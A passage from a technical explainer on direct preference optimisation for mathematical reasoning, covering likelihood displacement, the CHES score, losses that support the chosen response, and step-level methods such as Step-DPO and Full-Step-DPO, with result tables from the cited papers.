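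An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so this happens only if $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$. Gradients tend to be longer for responses that are long or improbable under the model. The risk is therefore greatest when the rejected response is longer or less likely than the chosen one, and it may grow during training as the rejected response becomes less probable. Wang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis consistent with this, in which DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones.

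### Evidence from single tokens

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Earlier papers had attributed the effect to limited model capacity, multi-token responses, multiple training examples or the SFT stage. To test whether any of these was necessary, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed.

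The probability of the chosen token fell in every run, by 0.21 to 0.96 at its lowest point. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They found similar results without the SFT stage and with IPO, another loss that depends only on the margin.

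Their explanation uses the vectors inside the model. The network turns the text so far into a vector called a hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding $W$, and a token's score is the inner product of the two. Training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden embedding along $W_w-W_l$, the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' unembeddings. Any other token whose unembedding points in that direction gains. At any moment, the chosen token's log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

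$$\langle W_w,W_l\rangle+\sum_{z\neq w,l}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\,W_w-W_l\rangle.$$

The first term is large when the two tokens are similar, and the second is large when the unembeddings of likely alternatives align with the difference between the two tokens' unembeddings. The unembeddings of "No" and "Never" presumably share a component that expresses disagreement. Subtracting one from the other removes much of that component, and the remainder can point towards "Yes".

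### The CHES score

With longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position matter as well. Razin and colleagues' formula for this case contains a coefficient for every pair of positions. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models they examined, so they set them all to one. The result is the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

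Here $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings along the chosen and rejected responses. The score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts more displacement. Computing it takes one pass over the data and no training. The derivation treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters and assumes very small updates, so the score's usefulness depends on how well it predicts displacement in real training.

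To test whether CHES score predicts displacement, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more displacement training caused. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen responses became more probable. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, nor the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

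CHES partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so extra tokens in the rejected response usually raise the score. As a rough illustration, suppose every hidden embedding were the same unit vector. A 200-token chosen response paired with a 300-token rejected one would score $200\times300-200^2=20{,}000$. With the lengths swapped, the score would be $-30{,}000$. Razin and colleagues noticed this pattern in their high-scoring pairs, but neither of the two alternative measures they compared was simply the difference in length, which might predict much of the same displacement.

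They then tested a realistic task, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same kind. DPO reduced Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. More than 70% of the prompts had produced two refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". The models generated the responses themselves, so displacement does not require off-policy data.

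### Are reasoning pairs more exposed?

Two solutions to the same problem usually share most of their numbers, operations and phrasing. Any identical opening drops out of the DPO gradient. After the first difference, the same words appear in slightly different contexts. In the pens problem, one solution adds £5 to £8 and the other adds £5 to £12. DPO raises the probability of "add £5" in the first context and lowers it in the second. Because the contexts are so alike, their hidden embeddings are probably alike too, so the two updates partly cancel, and "add £5" may become less likely even in the first solution.

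This is a prediction from the theory, and the evidence for it is incomplete. Razin and colleagues tested CHES on chat and refusal data, not on mathematics. Similar wording also does not always cause harm. In the PORT experiment, the chosen and rejected steps differed only in their digits, and DPO still raised the GSM8K score. Chat pairs can be alike too. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pair from UltraFeedback in which the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female."

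Displacement does occur on mathematical data. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 1,000 pairs of solutions to competition problems during DPO training. Both responses became less probable in 75.4% of the pairs, and both became more probable in 21.2%. In only 3.4% did the chosen response become more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intended. However, the chosen solutions were selected to be short and the rejected ones to be longer, which should make displacement worse by the argument above. The proportions could be quite different for ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

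*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) used such ordinary pairs, generated by Llama-2-70B-Chat. During DPO training, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell on GSM8K, especially if the model had first been trained on those solutions with SFT, and barely rose on MATH.

### Losses that support the chosen response

The simplest remedy is to penalise the fall directly. In *Smaug* (2024), Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

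$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-\lambda\max\!\left(0,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}\right)\right]\right).$$

The penalty is zero when the chosen response is at least as probable as under the reference model. Below that level, the penalty grows with the shortfall, multiplied by $\lambda$, and the loss pushes the chosen response up $1+\lambda$ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down.

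Pang and colleagues instead add an SFT term for the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the response's length in tokens. This negative log-likelihood term rewards every increase in the chosen response's probability, above the reference level as well as below it.

DPO-Shift, proposed by Yang and colleagues, weakens the push against the rejected response by multiplying its reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. It leaves the chosen response's term unchanged. When they computed gradients for UltraFeedback pairs, the overlap between the chosen and rejected responses' gradients was positive in 71.4% of cases. In those cases, pushing the rejected response down less leaves the chosen one more probable. A smaller $f$ also reduces the margin between the two responses, so they recommend values close to 1. They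 tested the method on chat data, where it improved on DPO's MT-Bench scores.

The table compares the losses on the three-answer example before training and after each of the two outcomes, with $\beta=1$, $\lambda=10$, $\alpha=1$ and $f=0.5$.

| Loss | Before training (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | Correct answer falls (0.40, 0.05, 0.55) | Correct answer rises (0.76, 0.10, 0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
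| DPO-Positive | 0.693 | 1.078 | 0.189 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 1.386 | 1.106 | 0.457 |
| DPO-Shift | 0.693 | 0.412 | 0.314 |

All three modified losses are lower when the correct answer becomes more likely. At these settings, only DPO-Positive gives the bad outcome a higher loss than no training. With $\beta=0.1$, the value that Pang and colleagues used on GSM8K, adding the likelihood term does this too, with a loss of 1.534 for the bad outcome and 1.386 for no training.

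On long solutions, the likelihood term is weaker at first than the table suggests, because it is divided by length. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, DPO gives the chosen response's gradient a weight of 0.05. For a 200-token solution and $\alpha=1$, the likelihood term adds 0.005, a tenth as much. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, while the likelihood term's weight stays the same. The two are about equal by the time the margin reaches 3, so the chosen response's gradient then has about twice the weight of the rejected response's. The likelihood term therefore has most of its influence late in training, on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

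### Results with the likelihood term

Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem and 20 to each MATH problem to build their pairs. They trained on these pairs, sampled again from the new model, and repeated this for three or four rounds. They also ran DPO without the extra term on the first round's pairs. Their third test, ARC-Challenge, consists of multiple-choice science questions.

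| Training of Llama-2-70B-Chat | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with likelihood term, first round | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |
| DPO with likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 20.8 | 86.7 |

With the same pairs, adding the likelihood term raised scores by 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. Running SFT before DPO did not have the same effect. DPO lowered the SFT model's scores by about 5 points on GSM8K and about 6 on MATH. Eurus showed the same pattern, but this experiment used on-policy data and a much larger model.

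The rejected solutions contributed more on GSM8K than on MATH. On GSM8K, the combined loss beat plain SFT on the chosen solutions by 7.9 points, so the model learned a good deal from the comparison with wrong solutions. Pang and colleagues found that SFT alone also made the rejected solutions more probable, which may be why it did worse. On MATH, the first-round advantage over SFT was only 0.9 points, little more than the sampling error on 5,000 problems, so most of the improvement there could have come from imitating the chosen solutions alone.

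Pang and colleagues also warn that the result may not carry over to solutions from other models. Their chosen and rejected solutions all had fairly high probability under the model at the start, unlike the GPT-written solutions in UltraInteract.

### Does displacement cause the loss of accuracy?

The usual reason for adding a likelihood term is that DPO tends to make preferred responses less likely, which researchers believe hurts reasoning (*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, 2024). Pang and colleagues' figures don't fit that belief neatly. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less probable, yet accuracy rose from 55.6% to 61.8%, probably because enough of the lost probability went to other correct solutions. On both MATH and ARC-Challenge, the chosen solutions' log-probability barely rose, but accuracy stayed flat on MATH and rose by 5 points on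 ARC-Challenge.

The success of the likelihood term isn't conclusive either, because the term both prevents displacement and trains the model to imitate correct solutions. Such imitation improved GSM8K and MATH scores without any preference loss. Comparing the full likelihood term with DPO-Positive could separate the two effects, because DPO-Positive's penalty applies only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was at the start of training.

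Changing the data can work better than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term stopped the fall in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement with the ordinary DPO loss by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. By analogy, pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution should be safer than pairs of two correct ones. But a refusal and a non-refusal differ throughout, while a correct and an incorrect solution may differ in a single digit, so filtering by CHES might discard some of the most informative pairs.

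*ChainPrune* comes close to testing pairs of two correct solutions. Pan and colleagues wanted to shorten the very long chains of thought of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. One baseline followed a recipe from the reasoning model Kimi k1.5. The chosen response is the shortest correct solution, and the rejected response is either a correct solution at least 1.5 times as long or a longer incorrect one. Plain DPO on these pairs lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 olympiad-level problems, and from 92.4% to 90.4% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, accuracy fell from 31.3% to 17.0%.

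In this comparison, the drop in accuracy under plain DPO came from the loss, not from shorter reasoning. Training on the same pairs with an added likelihood term made solutions to AIME problems just as short as plain DPO did, at about 6,100 tokens compared with 7,300 before training, and accuracy was 55.8%. On MATH500, solutions were even shorter than under plain DPO, and accuracy was 92.8%. These results are better evidence against plain DPO than a drop in accuracy alone.

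The result is still narrow. The short solutions themselves may explain part of the fall on MATH500, because SFT on the chosen solutions also lowered that score, to 90.8%. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model showed no general decline under plain DPO, losing less than a point on AIME 2024, staying level on LiveCodeBench, and gaining about two points on each of two other mathematics tests. Pan and colleagues also trained with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, at least ten times the rates that worked best for DPO in the comparison below, and larger updates could make displacement worse.

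### Pairwise and pointwise losses

If losing the chosen response's absolute probability were the main problem, losses that control it should do better on mathematics. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared the two types of loss, here in their simplest form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pairwise}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta s_w-\beta s_l\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pointwise}}=-\log\sigma(\beta s_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta s_l).$$

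Here $s$ is a response's score, which in DPO is the log-ratio to the reference model. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. It does change a pointwise loss, which pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, while NCA, APO-Zero, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise.

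For the mathematical part of the study, the team used about 53,000 pairs from UltraInteract, the same source as the Eurus experiments. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, then trained each model separately with each of the eight losses, trying several values of $\beta$ and the learning rate for every loss. They tested the best version of each on six sets of problems.

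DPO had the highest average score of the eight losses on both models. It raised the average from 22.2% to 30.2% on the smaller model and from 24.0% to 32.8% on the larger one. On GSM8K alone, the score rose from 66.8% to 83.0% on the smaller model and from 71.6% to 87.3% on the larger one. On the smaller model, the four pairwise losses averaged 29.7% and the pointwise losses 28.8%, but the two groups' scores overlapped. On the larger model, the averages were 32.3% and 30.8%, and every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one.

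This contradicts the earlier results, in which NCA beat DPO on UltraInteract. A better choice of $\beta$ for DPO is unlikely to explain the difference, because the best values, 0.1 and 0.05, were equal or close to the 0.1 used for Eurus. But the base models differed, and the pairs contained only written solutions to mathematical problems, without the multi-turn exchanges that accompanied DPO's worst losses in Eurus. Gorbatovski and colleagues also sampled answers at a temperature of 1, where a model can score higher just by concentrating its probability on answers it already favours. The gains did not extend to the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, the smaller model solved 2.9% before any fine-tuning, 0.8% after SFT and 1.1% after DPO.

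Their explanation for the pairwise advantage is that a pointwise loss keeps adjusting the scores of pairs the model already ranks correctly, partly by shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt together. A pairwise loss is unaffected by such shifts, which leaves more of the model's capacity for pairs it still gets wrong. Experiments with very small networks supported this explanation, but it remains a hypothesis for language models. DPO is usually criticised for the same insensitivity to common shifts, because it lets both responses in a pair lose probability. The property may therefore help or hurt, depending on the model and the data.

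The study also gives a reason not to add a likelihood term everywhere. Gorbatovski and colleagues used ORPO to train a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on chat data, with and without ORPO's built-in SFT term. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model prefers a model's responses to those of a reference system, the model scored 24.1% without the term and 13.4% with it. The term might hurt DPO less, because ORPO's preference loss already rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. Still, extra imitation of one answer seems to do more harm where many different answers are acceptable than it does in mathematics.

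## Does comparing single steps work better than comparing whole solutions?

Comparing single steps usually works slightly better, by about one or two points of accuracy where ordinary DPO trains stably. Some papers report far larger gaps, but those come from DPO runs that collapsed for reasons that are still unclear. The modified losses discussed so far attach one label to a whole solution, while step-level methods label a smaller piece of text.

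### One problem, two kinds of pair

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a failed solution. The task is to find the smallest positive integer $x$ for which $x+4609$ and 2104 leave the same remainder when divided by 12. The first three of the model's six steps are correct and reduce the problem to finding the remainder of $2104-4609=-2505$. In step 4 the model adds a multiple of 12 to get a positive number, but it calculates $-2505+12\times210$ as 30 instead of 15. Steps 5 and 6 correctly reduce 30 to 6, so the model's final answer is 6 instead of 3.

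A whole-solution pair compares these six steps with a separately sampled correct solution. As in the pens problem, DPO then lowers the probability of the five sound steps along with the faulty one. Lai and colleagues blame this for DPO's weak results in mathematics, since most failed solutions start correctly and go wrong midway.

In a step pair, the prompt contains the problem and the three correct steps, and the two responses are different versions of step 4. The rejected version is the one above. The chosen version divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get 3. The loss does not train the model to make the first three steps more or less likely, and the pair does not include steps 5 and 6.

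The only error in the rejected step is the figure 30. Its method, adding 12 until the number turns positive, is sound. But the chosen step uses a different method, so training also discourages the model from using one that works. The credit problem therefore remains within the step, on a smaller scale. The PORT experiment avoided this by changing only the digits.

### Step-DPO

The loss is the ordinary DPO loss with a longer prompt. If $s_{<k}$ stands for the correct steps before the first error, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the chosen and rejected versions of step $k$, it is

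$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x,s_{<k})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_{<k})}\right)\right].$$

Lai and colleagues put most of their work into the data. They have the model solve problems in numbered steps and keep the solutions with wrong final answers. GPT-4 or a person then checks each solution from the top until the first error. They give the model the problem with the correct steps before that error, sample several continuations, and keep those that reach the right answer. They take the first new step as the chosen one. A faulty step can still lead to a right answer by luck, so GPT-4 or a person may filter the chosen steps again.

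The chosen step therefore comes from the model itself. Lai and colleagues found that such steps worked better than corrections written by people or GPT-4. They argue that the model initially assigns those corrections a very low probability, which makes them hard to learn.

The method produced about 10,000 pairs, and training took fewer than 500 updates. The table gives accuracy before and after Step-DPO.

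| Starting model | MATH, before | MATH, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL (7B) | 51.7 | 53.2 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT (7B) | 52.9 | 54.1 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 | 55.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 54.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B-SFT | 54.6 | 56.5 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9 | 59.5 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
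| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 | 64.7 | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |

MATH scores rose by 1 to 3 points on all eight models. With 5,000 test problems, the sampling error on each score is about 0.7 points, so the smallest gains could be partly luck. But luck is unlikely to explain gains on every model. GSM8K scores rose by at most 1.6 points, partly because most of the models already solved about nine problems in ten.

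Lai and colleagues describe ordinary DPO's gains on multi-step problems as marginal. In their runs, the reward margin between preferred and rejected solutions stayed small and levelled off, and they take this as a sign that the model could not locate the errors. Step-DPO compares single steps instead, but it also uses GPT-4 to find the first error in a solution. This adds information that the final answer alone doesn't contain, and a whole-solution method given the same information might also improve.

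### Planting errors and weighting steps

Step-Controlled DPO, which Lu, Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, removes the need to search for errors. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a method for generating wrong solutions whose errors begin at a chosen step. It keeps the first steps of a correct solution and has the model continue from there at a higher sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until a continuation ends in a wrong answer. Since the kept steps are correct, the error must come later.

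In the congruence problem, Step-Controlled DPO could keep the three correct steps and sample until the model made a mistake such as the one in step 4. Training would not penalise the steps before the split, but it would still penalise the valid arithmetic in steps 5 and 6, because the rejected text runs to the end of the solution. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* reports strong results for the method on several open models.

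Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, object that Step-DPO ignores every step except one and depends on GPT-4 or people to find it. Their method keeps whole solutions but gives each step its own weight in the gradient. A process reward model, trained on the language model's own solutions, gives each step a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights are

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}\ \text{ in the chosen solution},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}\ \text{ in the rejected solution}.$$

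Training gives a stronger upward push to high-scoring steps in the chosen solution and a stronger downward push to low-scoring steps in the rejected one. The constant $\gamma$ controls how much the scores matter.

Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which makes the weights quite even. Suppose the reward model scores the first three steps of the failed congruence solution at 0.9 and the last three at 0.3. Each of the first three steps has a weight of 0.14 and each of the last three has 0.19, so the correct opening still receives 43% of the downward push, compared with 50% under equal weights. Even a step with a score of 0 gets only 1.65 times the weight of a step with a score of 1.

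The formula also adjusts for the number of steps, regardless of their scores. Ordinary DPO gives every step a weight of 1, so a ten-step solution has twice the total weight of a five-step one. In Full-Step-DPO, the weights on each side of the pair add up to 1. Likelihood displacement is most likely when the rejected response has the larger gradient, and this scaling reduces that imbalance, so some of the method's advantage over DPO may come from the scaling alone. Xu and colleagues say that the method becomes ordinary DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero, but by their formula each step in a $K$-step solution would then have a weight of $1/K$ instead of 1.

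### A baseline that collapsed

Xu and colleagues compared the three methods on four models.

| Base model | Test | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | GSM8K | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
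| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | GSM8K | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

DPO lowered MATH scores by 3.4 points on MetaMath-Mistral, 9.2 on Llama-3 and 33.9 on Qwen2. (The paper prints the last figure as 23.9, but the scores it reports differ by 33.9.) On GSM8K, the same three models lost 7.0, 16.2 and 61.0 points. DeepSeekMath's scores did not fall. Step-DPO stayed within two points of the starting score in every case, and Full-Step-DPO gained between 1.0 and 3.7 points.

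The Qwen2 result is hard to reconcile with the Step-DPO paper. Lai and colleagues trained and released this model, and DPO improved it slightly in their experiments. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, DPO also cut its average on five sets of simple word problems from 91.7% to 27.1%. Its score fell from 92.7% to 25.6% on one of these sets, AddSub, which requires only addition and subtraction. A model that fails at such simple problems has probably stopped producing usable answers, which is a more basic failure than losing reasoning skill.

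The amount of training may explain the collapse. For Full-Step-DPO, Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem, then paired each of the four correct solutions with the highest average step scores with each of the four incorrect ones with the lowest, giving 16 pairs. With about 10,000 problems, that makes up to 160,000 pairs, or 2,500 updates at their batch size of 64. Lai and colleagues needed fewer than 500. The paper gives no separate settings for the DPO baseline. If it used the same pairs, each solution appeared in four of them, and training could have greatly lowered the probabilities of both responses in a pair. Xu and colleagues also set $\beta$ to 0.05, half the usual value, which lets the model move further from the reference model. But training did not harm DeepSeekMath, so the outcome must also depend on the starting model.

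Xu and colleagues also had little reason to spend time finding settings that suited DPO, because they were proposing a rival to it. Lai and colleagues were in the same position but found no such collapse. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ separately for each of eight losses, DPO ranked first on mathematics. The 61-point drop therefore looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what whole-solution comparisons can achieve.

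The comparison between Step-DPO and Full-Step-DPO is also uneven. Full-Step-DPO scored 0.3 to 3.2 points higher on MATH, but it trained on up to 16 times as many pairs. Xu and colleagues also trained MetaMath-Mistral and Llama-3 with Step-DPO on Lai and colleagues' published dataset, so the chosen steps presumably came from other models, which removes one of Step-DPO's advantages.

### A comparison with a stable baseline

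Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, tested DPO and Step-DPO on three sets of harder mathematics problems, including proofs. They trained on 450 problems and took the labels for Step-DPO from a process reward model instead of GPT-4. Their own method, CU-DPO, has a model solve each problem in eight prescribed ways, such as working backwards or numerically, and a judge model scores every solution between 0 and 1. Training compares whole solutions, first pairing the one from the best approach with each of the other seven, then pairing better and worse solutions that take the same approach.

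| Model and training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), before | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 65.3 | 43.2 | 39.4 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 (8B), before | 61.5 | 39.4 | 35.2 |
| DPO | 62.7 | 40.6 | 36.3 |
| Step-DPO | 63.9 | 41.6 | 37.1 |
| CU-DPO | 67.2 | 45.9 | 41.3 |

Here DPO raised every score by about a point, and Step-DPO added between 0.7 and 1.5 points more. Each test has 150 problems, so Step-DPO's advantage is only one or two problems per test. Step-DPO scored higher than DPO in all six comparisons, but both models were tested on the same problems, so the six results are not independent.

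CU-DPO compares whole solutions and gained considerably more than Step-DPO, which suggests that the choice of solutions can matter more than whether the method compares steps or whole solutions. But CU-DPO trained on 5,830 pairs, while Step-DPO's data started from a single solution to each training problem, and the inventors of one method again ran the others. The figures also call for some caution, because the starting scores come from a single run without random sampling and should therefore match a whole number of correct answers, but 64.2% of 150 problems is 96.3.

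Training with CU-DPO and then Step-DPO gave the best results, reaching 71.9% on DeepMath with the DeepSeek model. Mohsin and colleagues' explanation is that CU-DPO teaches the model which approach to take and Step-DPO teaches it to carry that approach out. Step-DPO can't teach a model to begin differently when its pairs start in the middle of a solution. When they split the training problems by how much the choice of approach mattered, Step-DPO gained 2.1 points where it mattered most and 3.8 where it mattered less.

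### Credit from many pairs

DPO works on mathematics even though a whole-solution pair penalises many correct steps, because most of those misplaced penalties can cancel out over many pairs.

Suppose a model always opens the congruence problem with the same three steps. It then either divides, which leads to the right answer 80% of the time, or adds multiples of 12, which does so 40% of the time. If it chooses each method half the time, it succeeds on 60% of attempts. Two-thirds of its correct solutions use division, but only a quarter of its incorrect ones do. In randomly matched pairs, division therefore appears more often in the chosen solution than in the rejected one, so training makes division more likely and adding less likely. The three opening steps appear in both solutions of every pair, so their effects on the training update cancel exactly.

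The same holds in general at the start of training, if the pairs for a problem are random samples from the model itself. Let $p$ be the model's probability of solving the problem. Since $p$ is the total probability of all correct solutions, the average gradient of $\log\pi$ over correct solutions is $\nabla p/p$. The incorrect solutions have a total probability of $1-p$, so their average is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. The expected difference, which sets the direction of DPO's first update, is

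$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]=\frac{\nabla p}{p}+\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}.$$

This points in the direction that raises the model's success rate fastest. Under these conditions, the penalty on correct steps is random noise, which more pairs reduce. But the conditions are strict. If GPT-4 writes the chosen solutions, as it often did in UltraInteract, the model's own wording of a correct step may appear only in rejected solutions, so nothing offsets the penalty. With one pair per problem, there is little averaging to reduce the noise, and after the first update the stored solutions are no longer fully on-policy.

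Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues reach a related conclusion about the end of training in *From r to Q\** (2024), where they treat each token as an action. Suppose the only reward $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a partial solution $s$ is then

$$V(s)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\mid s\big],$$

which rises with the reference model's chance of finishing correctly from $s$. For the optimal policy, the implicit reward of each token $a$ is the change in value that it brings about:

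$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=V(s,a)-V(s).$$

Over a whole solution, these changes add up to the final reward minus the value of the prompt. The prompt's value is the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in the DPO loss. In the failed congruence solution, take $\beta=1$ and suppose the reference model has an 80% chance of success up to the end of step 3 and a 10% chance after the error in step 4. The value is 0.86 at the start, 0.16 after the error and 0 at the end. The first three steps therefore have an implicit reward of 0, step 4 has −0.71, and the last two steps share −0.16. A perfectly trained DPO model would thus assign most of the negative reward to the step with the error, even though every label covered a whole solution.

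The result describes an ideal case in which there are enough pairs to cover the possible solutions. A single pair constrains only the totals, so a model can reach the same loss whether it penalises only the wrong step or spreads the penalty evenly over all six. Comparing steps directly should need fewer examples to find the error.

### Advantages instead of errors

For a single step, the advantage used in PPO is the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. In the example above, dividing has an advantage of $0.8-0.6=+0.2$ and adding has one of −0.2. Setlur, Garg and colleagues argue in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data* (2024) that incorrect solutions are useful when training can recover each step's advantage from the pairs. They report that training on such pairs gives the same improvement as training on correct solutions alone with about eight times as many synthetic examples.

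*GPO* (2025) proves a closely related result. Suppose two continuations start from the same partial solution, both come from the reference model, and the one with the higher advantage is the chosen one. Then the best policy under step-level DPO is also the solution of

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(y_i)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This amounts to imitating the reference model's own steps with more weight on the helpful ones. At $\beta=0.1$, a step with an advantage of +0.2 gets a weight of 7.4, and one with an advantage of −0.2 gets 0.14. In the experiments, the version of DPO that focuses on critical steps beat ordinary DPO on all seven test scores, by 1 to 7 points.

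A step's advantage doesn't always match its correctness. Adding multiples of 12 is a correct method, but it has a negative advantage because the model often makes mistakes while using it. A wrong step can have an advantage close to zero if the model usually notices the mistake and recovers. Training on pairs built from the first error, as in Step-DPO, teaches the model to avoid incorrect statements, whereas training on advantages also teaches it to prefer methods it can carry out reliably.

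*CPL* (2024) criticises first-error pairs for exploring too few lines of reasoning and uses estimated advantages in the step-level loss. Other methods, described in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), search a tree of possible steps and pair steps that have high estimated values with steps that have low ones. The estimates take a lot of computation and are imprecise. With eight sampled continuations, an estimated success rate of 80% has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so an advantage of 20 points is easy to miss.

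In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from step labels, in that the extra data required grows only as a power of the number of steps. The proof assumes that the training data cover the kinds of steps a good policy would take. If they do, comparing many solutions that share some steps and differ in others reveals which steps matter, much as in the division example.

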